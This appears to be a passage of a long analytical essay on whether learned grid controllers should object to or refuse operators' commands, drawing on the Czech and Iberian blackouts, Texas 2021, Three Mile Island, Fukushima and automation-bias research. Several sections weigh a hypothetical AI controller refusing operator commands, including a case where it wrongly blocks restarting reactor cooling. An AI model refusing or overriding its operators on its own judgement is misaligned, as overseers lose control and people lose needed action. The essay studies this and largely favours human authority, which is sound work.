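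Just before the July 2025 Czech grid incident, ČEPS's calculations showed that losing line V411 would load line V208 to 98.2%, so the N-1 check called for no remedy on V208. V411 failed at 11:51, and within a minute between 340 and 440 MW of generation was also lost. The load on V208 reached 126% and later about 143%. The two losses were linked, since several plants changed their control mode within seconds of the line failure, and one had a boiler outage because of a stuck valve. The expert panel's final findings, in ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), identify the unexpected drop in generation as the cause of the growing overloads.

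The operators found no layout change that would relieve V208, and they judged redispatch too slow. After about eight minutes, an operator opened V208 to save it from permanent damage. Three seconds later, protection opened one of the area's two remaining connections, and the other opened almost at once. The area was about 1,800 MW short of generation and collapsed in under a second. The country lost 28% of its demand, and oEnergetice.cz reports that about a million customers were affected.

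A controller might have objected to the order to open V208. One of the other two connections was already at 115.5% of its rating, and its protection would act at 144%. A simulation of the order might have shown the flow passing that value, although the missing data would have made the forecast uncertain. The controller could have offered few alternatives. The operator could have deliberately cut off some customers in the area, or left V208 overloaded and risked ruining it. Even so, with the warning, the operator would have known that the choice was between damage to one line and the possible loss of the whole area.

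Companies could check more combinations of failures in advance, but a grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single failures and almost half a million possible pairs. Securing the grid against every pair would also leave far more capacity unused. oEnergetice.cz reports that the final Czech investigation recommended tighter operating standards and more preventive measures. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, likewise concluded that the circumstances behind the 2025 Iberian blackout "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The company has an interest in that conclusion, which suggests that it met the required standard.

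### How learned controllers handle N-1

A controller trained only to prevent overloads may have no reason to prepare for the next failure. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) measured how much that preparation helps on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They started with two rule-based programs, which they called experts. Both did nothing until some line reached 97% of its limit. The greedy expert then simulated every available switching action and chose the one that gave the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line. The N-1 expert first discarded actions that would immediately overload a line. For each remaining action, it simulated the loss of individual lines, one at a time, and it chose the action with the lowest loading in the worst case.

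The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the N-1 expert on the intact grid and the greedy expert on grids with one line out. On new data, it picked the same action as the expert about 76% of the time. They also built a hybrid, which simulated the network's choice before using it and used the N-1 expert when a line was overloaded. They tested all of these programs by counting the days each completed without a collapse, both on the intact grid and on one where a random line went out for four hours twice a day.

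| Program | Days completed, intact grid | Days completed, random outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 59.8% | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy expert | 99.7% | 81.8% | 0.68 seconds |
| N-1 expert | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 seconds |
| Imitation alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.0006 seconds |
| Imitation with N-1 expert | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.09 seconds |

The two experts were nearly equal on the intact grid. Planning for failures helped only when lines began to fail, so a test without outages would have made the greedy expert look almost as good. The hybrid did better than the expert it imitated and was about 50 times faster. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the network favoured common actions, which may work in a wider range of conditions than rare ones.

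The N-1 expert falls far short of the N-1 rule. Its list omitted the lines whose loss made the grid almost impossible to run, which are the ones a real operator would most need to know about. The researchers also replaced it with the greedy expert during random outages. And because it acted only when a line was loaded above 97%, it would do nothing in the three-line example with one line out for maintenance, even though the other two lines would be at 90% and one more failure would black out the city.

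Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a learned program against several failures at once on a 14-substation grid. They raised the grid's load by 25% and had a simulated opponent keep disconnecting lines. With one to five lines out at the start, the program kept the grid running for an average of 95 to 99 steps out of 100. Without it, the average fell from 70 steps after one initial failure to less than one after five. The program did slightly worse after one failure than after five, although five should be harder. They compared the program only with doing nothing, so the results do not establish that it would beat a simple rule.

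More recent work still combines learning with other methods. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a method known for mastering board games, and found that reinforcement learning was not enough without some rules from grid practice. Their program worked best when it observed only line loads, which may help with overloads but gives it no direct information about voltage. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a program that narrows down its options by using a neural network to predict the risk of overload after each action. It was fast and performed well, but specialised methods did better on a larger grid of 118 substations.

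A controller can check a command for N-1 security without having learned N-1 security itself. The N-1 expert took 4.7 seconds per decision because it had to check many possible actions against many possible failures. An operator's command is a single action, so the controller needs to go through the list of failures only once, with the same kind of contingency program control rooms already use.

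## How long does a person have to decide?

A controller can check a single command against the list of contingencies in seconds, but its objection is useful only if the operator can read it and reply before any harm occurs. Depending on the problem, the operator may have hours to reply or no time at all.

### From a tenth of a second to half an hour

Protection equipment typically disconnects a short-circuited line in about a tenth of a second. If a large power plant fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall and other generators automatically raise their output. In continental Europe, the reserves held for this purpose must be fully active within 30 seconds. A central program then adjusts generators over several minutes to bring the frequency back to its target.

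Operators usually need minutes to notice a problem, choose a remedy, test it, and then switch equipment remotely or phone someone who can act. Help from a power plant can take much longer, as ČEPS found after the Czech blackout.

North American rules set a deadline for ending the most dangerous violations, those of an interconnection reliability operating limit. Exceeding such a limit could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading outages. Each limit has a maximum time, T_v, for which the grid can exceed it before the risk to the wider system becomes unacceptable. T_v is at most 30 minutes. According to FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), FERC understood the definition to permit a violation only for a limited time after a contingency, while operators are acting to end it, and NERC agreed.

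Much of that time may be gone before anyone makes a decision. Roughly:

time to decide = time until harm − time to notice − time for the remedy to work

Suppose the loss of a line leaves the flow into a region 300 MW above such a limit, with a T_v of 30 minutes. The only remedy is to reduce one plant's output, which takes 20 minutes at 15 MW a minute. If operators learn of the violation from a contingency program that runs every five minutes, they may have only five minutes left to decide. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from a US electricity research institute, notes that some of these programs run only every 10 or 15 minutes. With a 15-minute interval, operators could miss the deadline even if they decided instantly. A controller that detected the violation sooner would give them more time, even if it had no authority to act.

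### Deciding in advance

For faster problems, people decide beforehand what the equipment should do. In automatic load shedding, relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages as the frequency falls past thresholds. Engineers choose those thresholds and the size of each block long before an emergency.

A remedial action scheme responds to a more specific event. The scheme in the three-line case, for example, cuts both generation and demand if a second line fails. In North America, a reliability coordinator has to approve a new scheme before it enters service. Under a standard that NERC proposed in 2017, coordinators must also monitor the status of these schemes. Operators can arm many of them when needed and disarm them afterwards. In the three-line case, the operator would arm the scheme before taking the first line out and disarm it once all three were back, because a false trigger would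 needlessly cut off part of the city.

People therefore keep authority over actions that happen too fast for them to approve one by one. Delegating to a learned controller in this way is harder, because people cannot predict its behaviour as reliably as a relay's. A company could still delegate only certain actions under measured conditions. For example, it could let the controller choose which of six devices to connect when the voltage has been above 420 kilovolts for five seconds, and require approval for anything else.

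Decisions made in advance work only for the dangers their designers anticipated. ENTSO-E found that automatic load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency in the Czech incident because the isolated area had lost too much of its supply. In Spain and Portugal, the load-shedding scheme responded to the wrong problem.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The blackout began with high voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage unless something absorbs it. Operators can connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional power plants can also absorb it and adjust the amount automatically as the voltage changes. Spain's wind and solar plants instead absorbed an amount proportional to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further.

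Wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that day. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), only ten conventional plants were providing voltage support, fewer than usual. Few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. The operators had told another plant to connect, but it was not ready in time.

Shortly after noon, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Following an agreed procedure, operators in Spain and France cut exports, reconnected lines and changed the control mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. The Spanish operators also disconnected some reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings. These measures stopped the oscillations but left many lines more lightly loaded, which pushed the voltage up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on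 the panel's findings, and Bialek give the timing of what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First episode of oscillations |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second episode |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages are within limits but start to rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
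| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The collapse took 84 seconds from the start of the voltage rise and 27 seconds from the loss of the Granada transformer. Even that loss would have been hard to interpret. Modern Power Systems reports that the voltage on the transformer's 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. The transformer's protection had reacted to high voltage on the other side. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Some of them had protection set to trip at lower voltages than the rules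 allowed.

At 12:32, operators had connected about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors. ENTSO-E found that they could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch the reactors manually. The panel's report, as quoted by Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026), concluded that events left "limited time for effective operational response". Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* makes a stronger claim in its own words, that such failures unfold "faster than human operators can respond".

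Automatic load shedding was fast enough but had the wrong trigger, falling frequency. When it disconnected customers, it also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage again. Bialek notes that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency, usually gives other controls more time. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Spain would still have lost step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

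### Earlier chances to act

The operators had much more time before 12:32 and used a lot of it for switching. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, put five lines into service and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current equipment. Contingency programs that run at intervals of five minutes or more cannot keep up with that pace, so operators may not know that the grid has entered a dangerous state. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's large electricity companies, sponsored EPRI's review, and both have an interest in how much blame falls on the grid operator. According to Bialek, Spain's regulator opened investigations into the grid operator and the power companies in April 2026.

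Operators also could not see in real time how far the reactive power from generators fell short of what the system required, according to pv magazine's account of the final report. But EPRI's review of phone recordings suggests they knew that the south had too few plants capable of controlling voltage. They cited the order in which the market dispatched plants as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they had the authority to depart from that order. An earlier warning might have achieved little unless the operators also knew they could spend money to act on it.

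### What the panel recommended

Power Magazine reports that the panel wants grid companies to control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a weaker recommendation, to analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. In both accounts, the unused reactors were a problem. The panel also recommended that generators adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible, that operators be able to see the remaining reactive power reserves, and that emergency schemes respond to fast changes in voltage. All these recommendations are voluntary.

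Other countries already use automatic switching. EPRI reports that the French grid company has it on about half of its reactors and similar devices. When a fault lasted seven seconds in Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. Automatic switching might not have been enough in Spain, though. Red Eléctrica argues that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that power plants were supposed to provide. This argument shifts responsibility to the plants, but ENTSO-E also found that voltage support from conventional plants was ineffective.

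By the time the Granada transformer disconnected, a request for a person's approval would almost certainly have come too late. That is a good argument for automatic voltage control, but not for a learned controller in particular, because a relay can connect a reactor at a fixed voltage without any training. A learned controller would also have faced a kind of blackout new to Europe, and it would have had little data on rooftop solar panels and incorrect assumptions about when plants would disconnect. It might have warned the operators during the ten minutes after the oscillations stopped, but the blackout provides no evidence that it would have.

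### Texas, February 15, 2021

In Texas, people did act in time. Extreme cold had disabled many power plants, and the state's grid has only weak links to its neighbours. ERCOT's operators ordered the first power cuts at around 1:20 am, but plants kept failing and the frequency kept falling. At 1:51 am it dropped below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protection equipment would have disconnected many of the remaining plants, which would probably have brought down the whole grid.

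The operators ordered much larger cuts, for a total of 10,500 MW by about 2 am. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that the frequency was below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, so the grid had a little over four and a half minutes left. The lowest frequency was 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 hertz at which automatic load shedding would have started.

The operators could see the frequency falling, knew that cutting demand would raise it, and had the authority to order the cuts, which distribution companies already had plans to carry out. In Spain, the operators would have had to recognise a new kind of failure and choose the right reactors in less than a minute and a half. A controller's estimate of how long an operator needs should therefore depend on how familiar the problem is and whether a remedy is ready, as well as on how fast the grid is changing.

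### Real time, the same day and the day ahead

When operators have time, they can do more than approve or reject a plan. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) presents three ways for operators and software to work together at TenneT, based on two control-room sessions in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. Forecasts become more reliable as an event approaches, but operators have less time to act on them, so the operator has a different task at each stage.

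In real time, the software reports that an element has failed and that the grid is violating its safety limits. The operator looks at the existing plans, which cover single failures, and wants to know whether they would still work after another failure. To get an answer quickly, the operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes. The software shows the resulting plans and their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one.

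Later the same day, forecasts are moderately uncertain. The operator starts from a substation layout that appears in many of the good plans, fixes it and asks the software to optimise a second substation. If some congestion remains, the operator fixes both and runs another search. The result is a set of measures to introduce one after another as conditions worsen. The software keeps checking them against new forecasts and alerts the operator if they are no longer effective.

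A day ahead, forecasts may disagree about where congestion will occur. The operator asks for a plan for each of two forecasts, then has the software test each plan against the other forecast. Even if one plan works for both, the operator may wait before using it, because there is still time for the forecasts to change.

Koster and colleagues did not test whether these patterns lead to better or faster decisions than GridOptions does. All three leave the choice to the operator, and even the fastest may take minutes, so none would have fitted into the last 84 seconds in Spain.

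### Asking only when an answer can arrive

A controller should contest a command or escalate a decision only if it expects an answer early enough to carry it out before the harm occurs. It should also tell the operator how long they have to reply. If an overload will become dangerous in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 12, the operator has 8 minutes. The operator should also know in advance what the controller will do if no reply comes.

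Objecting to an urgent command also delays it. In the Czech incident, the operators had about eight minutes before they opened V208, so a five-second warning would have used little of that time. A warning three seconds before Spain started to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe would have come too late for anyone to read. If no answer can arrive in time, the controller should take only actions that people have approved in advance for those conditions, leave the rest to the protection systems, and report what it did.

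A controller can misjudge how much time operators have to decide. At 12:32:00 on April 28, Spain's voltages were within limits and the oscillations had stopped, so a controller might have concluded that the operators had plenty of time. Its authority to act without asking should therefore depend on measurements, such as a voltage rising too fast, rather than on its forecast of when harm will occur.

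## Are there commands that automation should not obey?

Operators can make the wrong decision even when they have plenty of time. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically within two minutes, operators cut it back, and the reactor's core overheated. The accident is strong evidence against a rule that human decisions should always override automation. But some of the plant's automation also did harm that morning, and at Fukushima in 2011 a manager was probably right to disobey an order.

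### Three Mile Island

Pumps at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 circulated water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with a cushion of steam above it, controlled that pressure. Operators also used the tank's water level to judge how much water was in the whole cooling system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a preliminary chronology of the accident in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), eight days after the accident happened.

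At about 4 am on March 28, the plant lost its feedwater, the separate water supply that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically about ten seconds after the feedwater loss. The fuel kept giving off heat, as it does long after a shutdown. Backup feedwater pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water for eight minutes.

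The relief valve should have closed again within about 15 seconds, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. A light on the control panel indicated only that the valve's power had gone off, and the operators assumed the valve had shut.

After two minutes the pressure had fallen to 1,600 pounds per square inch, and a system called high-pressure injection automatically began pumping water into the reactor. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising. Steam was forming elsewhere in the cooling system, so the tank looked full while the reactor was losing water. As many alarms sounded, the operators worried that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water, with no steam cushion left to absorb changes in pressure. They switched off one injection pump after four and a half minutes and a second one six minutes later. They soon restarted injection, but for long periods it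 was off or too weak. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the operators had cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

The main coolant pumps were also vibrating, and the operators switched them off in two stages, after 75 and 100 minutes, to protect them. Steam in the pipes then prevented the remaining water from circulating by itself. The core soon started to heat up, and the operators did not isolate the leaking valve until about 2 hours and 20 minutes into the accident. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if nobody had throttled the injection.

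The decision to stop the coolant pumps shows the risk of copying grounds for refusal from one set of rules to another. If a controller had borrowed TOP-001's exception for equipment requirements and refused to run the pumps beyond their vibration limits, it would have saved the pumps but helped to destroy the core.

### Three rules in three weeks

The NRC changed its instructions on overriding safety systems twice in April 1979. On April 1, in *IE Bulletin No. 79-05* (1979), it asked plants of the same design as Three Mile Island to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions "without sufficient cause". The operators at Three Mile Island had believed they had sufficient cause, so this wording might not have stopped them. Four days later the NRC removed the exception. On April 21, in *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), it added a narrower one that let operators override a safety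 system if its continued operation would make the plant unsafe. Its example was injection that threatened the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. According to the NRC's *Task II.K*, a later summary of the reforms, the restriction and its exception then applied to all operating plants.

The NRC also stated when operators could stop high-pressure injection that had started because of low pressure. They could stop it if both low-pressure pumps were delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes. Otherwise, they could stop it only if it had run for 20 minutes and the water entering and leaving the reactor was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the current pressure. If they could not maintain that margin, they had to restart injection.

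Under these conditions, the operators at Three Mile Island could not have switched off the first pump when they did. Injection had been running for only two and a half minutes, and the coolant was close to boiling. A clock, a few thermometers and a pressure gauge would have been enough to identify the mistake.

### Running to completion

Under a related rule for equipment design, a safety system must complete any protective action it starts, and it returns to normal only when an operator deliberately resets it. Without this rule, injection that started at 1,600 pounds per square inch might stop as soon as the pressure rose slightly above that value, then have to start again.

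The principle is older than the accident. IEEE 279, an engineering standard from 1971, defined a protective function as including both the "initiation and completion of the protective action". Its successor, IEEE 603, covers a wider range of safety systems. The matching US regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a(h), makes these standards binding. As the NRC explains in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), the version that applies depends on a plant's age:

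| Plant | Required standard |
|---|---|
| Construction permit before January 1, 1971 | The plant's original licensing basis, or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Construction permit from 1971 to May 1999 | IEEE 279 or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Application on or after May 13, 1999 | IEEE 603-1991 |

In December 2025, the NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a US think tank, lists October 30, 2026, as the planned date for the final rule. The change should matter little here because the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) found no substantive difference between the 1991 and 2018 editions.

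The completion rule protects against a flickering signal or an accidental reset, but it does not prevent an operator from deliberately turning off a pump. The NRC's 1979 bulletins dealt with that risk through procedures and training. The only physical barriers they required were locks or similar controls on manual valves that could cut off the backup feedwater.

Operators can start a safety action more easily than they can stop one. IEEE 279 requires a way to start every protective action by hand, according to a guide from the AEC, the NRC's predecessor. An operator can therefore start emergency cooling at once, but has to check certain conditions before stopping it. A learned controller could follow the same rule wherever one direction is clearly safer, obeying commands in that direction at once and checking conditions before obeying the reverse. Grid commands often have no clearly safer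 direction, because opening a line may protect that line but overload the next one.

### Permission to break the rules

US nuclear law also allows for cases where written limits are wrong for the situation. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant's staff may depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications (its binding operating limits) in an emergency. The departure must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no obvious way to protect the public adequately within the rules. The NRC's notice *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* adds that a licensed senior operator or someone of higher rank must approve the departure.

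The NRC has kept this permission for new types of reactor. Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), the Part 53 section on staffing, repeats the emergency provision almost unchanged and requires approval before anyone acts under it. A reactor operator with a general licence can give that approval at some of the new plants.

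This provision does not let software approve a departure. A controller that enforced every technical specification without exception could block an action that a senior operator had lawfully approved to protect the public. But letting the controller set limits aside on its own judgement would give it a power that the NRC reserves for licensed people. It can avoid both problems by reporting which limit an action would break and prompting the operator to identify who approved it.

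### The seawater order at Fukushima

On March 12, 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, workers were pumping fresh water into the Unit 1 reactor with a fire engine, and the supply was running out. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, was also head of the plant's emergency centre, according to the Japanese government's investigation in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*. At 2:54 pm he ordered a switch to seawater. An explosion damaged the hoses 42 minutes later, and workers had to set up a new line.

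TEPCO, the plant's owner, gives the rest of the timeline in *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*. At around 6:05 pm, staff learned by teleconference that the industry minister had issued a legal order to inject seawater. Injection began at 7:04 pm. About 20 minutes later, TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office reported that the office had not yet approved it. After consulting the plant, headquarters decided to suspend injection. The liaison expected only a short pause. Yoshida judged that water was the most important defence against a worse accident and kept the pumps running.

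The decision was sound given what Yoshida knew. The reactor needed cooling, fresh water was running out, and headquarters had no technical reason for stopping. Its staff assumed that the prime minister and advisers were still debating the matter. The order to stop also conflicted with the minister's earlier order, so Yoshida was not simply replacing an order with a personal opinion. This account of the disagreement within TEPCO comes from TEPCO itself.

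Yoshida had better information than headquarters because he was close to the equipment. The operators at Three Mile Island were also at the plant, but they relied on a misleading water level and were wrong. A controller would often be more like those operators than like Yoshida, because it would get its information through the same instruments and could not go and look at the equipment.

### When the automatic action is wrong

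Automation also did harm at Three Mile Island. Seven and a half minutes into the accident, a pump started automatically inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. It sent highly radioactive water released by the relief valve to a neighbouring building, where some of it overflowed onto the floor. The NRC identified gas from this water as the main source of the radioactive noble gases that escaped from the site.

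The pump had started as designed, but the water should have stayed where it was. The containment was not designed to close its outlets when emergency cooling began, so at that stage people had to stop the transfer. The NRC's remedy was partly another automatic action. It told plants of this design to make the containment close automatically in such cases, except for lines needed to cool the core. It also had them check whether high radiation would block a transfer and whether resetting a safety system could accidentally start one.

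Grid operators may have no time to intervene. In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed about five seconds after automatic load shedding began to make the high voltage worse, so nobody could have recognised the problem and stopped the load shedding in time. An override is useful only if the automated action lasts long enough for operators to use it.

### What protected actions have in common

Regulators make emergency injection hard to interrupt partly because it is easy to describe. A plant has few such actions, and each has a simple trigger that engineers chose in advance, such as a pressure below 1,600 pounds per square inch. The system must also keep working if any one component fails, so it cannot depend on a single instrument. A needless start usually just interrupts electricity production, but it can have worse effects, as the NRC accepted when it made an exception for the reactor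 vessel.

A learned controller's judgement has almost none of these features. It could object to any of thousands of switching actions, in combinations of load and weather that nobody has listed. Training fixes its behaviour in advance, but engineers cannot tell from its weights what will trigger an objection, the way they can tell from a relay's settings what will trip it.

Extra copies of the controller would not provide a backup for its judgement, because copies with the same training and data would probably make the same mistake at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC's policy requires developers to show that they have identified and addressed such weaknesses before a digital safety system is ready for use at a plant. A separate check with its own measurements would help more than another copy.

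Needlessly refusing a command on a grid is also more dangerous than needlessly cooling a reactor. Engineers can usually shut a reactor down and keep it cool, but a grid has no equivalent state that is safe for everyone. Refusing to energize a line protects a crew working on it, but may prolong a blackout if the crew has already left.

### Where refusals should sit

One view is that any refusals belong in separate protection systems. Engineers would write a short list of forbidden actions, connect each to reliable measurements and test it without the learned controller. A vendor could then retrain the controller without changing which commands are blocked. Operators would know the list, and the company could specify who may bypass an item and how. Three Mile Island fits this view well, because the NRC's fixed conditions for stopping injection would have prevented the operators' mistake. A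 similar rule would also have kept water flowing at Fukushima.

The best reply is that the NRC wrote those conditions after the accident. Fixed rules tend to cover failures that engineers have already seen or imagined. A capable controller might compare pressure, temperature and water level and recognise a leak that no rule covers. If it could only object, frightened operators might overrule it, as they overruled the automatic injection. On this view, the controller should be able to refuse at least the few commands it can tell would cause a disaster.

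US law already allows software to refuse commands in one situation. Part 53 permits load following, in which a reactor changes its output to match grid demand, if something at the plant can immediately refuse demands that could challenge safe operation or that the equipment cannot meet. This can be an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with stricter settings than those normally relied on to protect the reactor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that these provisions are new and unique to Part 53. However, they concern demands for more or less power. They do not give software a right to refuse the plant's own operators, and they do not address systems that learn from data.

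The argument for built-in refusal also assumes that the controller would recognise a new kind of accident better than the people who designed the rules, which is far from certain. The President's Commission found that the NRC had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, so designers of a training simulator at the time might well have left out a small leak through a stuck valve. A controller trained on that simulator could have learned the operators' mistake, that a high water level means too much water, and refused to let anyone restart the injection.

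On current evidence, it is better for a separate protection system to refuse commands than for the learned controller to do so, but the controller can help engineers identify more commands to refuse. If it repeatedly flags one kind of command and investigations show that the warnings were correct, engineers can work out the physical condition behind them. They can then turn that condition into a fixed rule, test it on past incidents and decide whether operators should be able to bypass it.

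## How well do operators judge and take over from automation?

If protection systems refuse only a short list of commands, the operator still decides everything else. That works only if the operator can tell good advice from bad and can run the grid when the controller stops. Automation can weaken both abilities. In experiments, mostly with students, people tended to cope worse with a failure when the automation had done more of the work. A study of licensed nuclear operators did not find this, but it did not test what happens when software gives bad advice.

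### How automation changes the operator's job

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a program's output instead of checking it against other information. It can lead an operator to open the wrong line because a program recommended it, or to miss an overload because the program raised no alarm. A related problem is complacency, where people monitor a program less closely because it has worked well for a long time. This is partly a reasonable use of time, since almost every check finds nothing if a program is right 999 times out of 1,000. But the operator's check may be the only protection against the remaining error.

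Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. A grid operator, for example, might notice that a breaker has opened, understand that a line is now out of service, and expect the neighbouring line to overload when demand peaks in the evening. Operators can lose this awareness even if the software makes no mistakes, because they have less reason to follow power flows when a program does the switching.

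Psychologists warned in 1983 that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including the rare and difficult cases. Operators then need more skill but get less practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant may have run it by hand for years, but their successors will not have that experience. Operators also need time to build a mental picture of the plant, which consists largely of predictions and plans, so someone who has to take over suddenly starts without one.

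Suppose a controller has done all the routine switching in a region for five years. During a storm, with two lines already out, it detects conditions outside its training and hands control to an operator hired three years ago. The operator may never have chosen a substation layout on a heavily loaded grid, and now has to do so within minutes.

Grid engineers still get this practice because they work out most remedies by hand. Mussi and colleagues argue that as AI systems take over more of the thinking, they should preserve such skills. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, suggest that designers often automate a person's analysis when they only meant to support it, which can turn the decision-maker into a passive supervisor.

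### Better routine work, worse recovery

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the findings of a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Software can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The degree of automation is higher if the software handles more of the later stages or leaves the person less say within a stage.

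The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
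|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine performance but worse performance when people had to take over. Wickens and Onnasch's team call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. But of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no change and two found an improvement. The average result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

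The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared software that only analysed the situation with software that also helped choose an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This may be because choosing an action forces people to understand the situation, and they lose that understanding when software chooses for them. The researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the main results, and six experiments are not many, so the pattern needs further testing.

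If the pattern holds for grids, it matters how software helps operators. A contingency program that reports a possible overload leaves the operator to choose a remedy, while a tool such as TenneT's GridOptions also proposes one. A controller that contests commands might harm operators' skills less than one that recommends actions, because operators have to work out what to do first.

The meta-analysis gives the direction of these effects but not their size. It ranked two conditions differently only if the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference, so a correlation of −0.34 could reflect a delay of a few seconds or a much more serious loss of control. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three experiments tested experts in realistic simulations.

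### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. The crews followed operating procedures with the help of a computer system, which the researchers set to four levels of automation, from manual to high.

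While the crews were testing the plant's pressure relief system, a relief valve stuck open, much as one had at Three Mile Island. The procedure software could not continue, and the crews had to notice the problem and close a second valve to stop the leak. The stuck valve kept causing trouble because further disturbances, including an automatic reactor shutdown, made the plant rely on the relief system again.

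More automation did not significantly affect how well the crews handled the failure or how heavy they found the workload. Their situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, an earlier presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), describes other simulator studies with similar results. In a 2009 study, software took a plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts analysed these, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

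In another study, on a simulator at the French power company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming performance after a failure. This is weaker evidence about expert crews because the participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. Most were also engineers, although the presentation lists them in one place as licensed operators.

### Objections to the nuclear study

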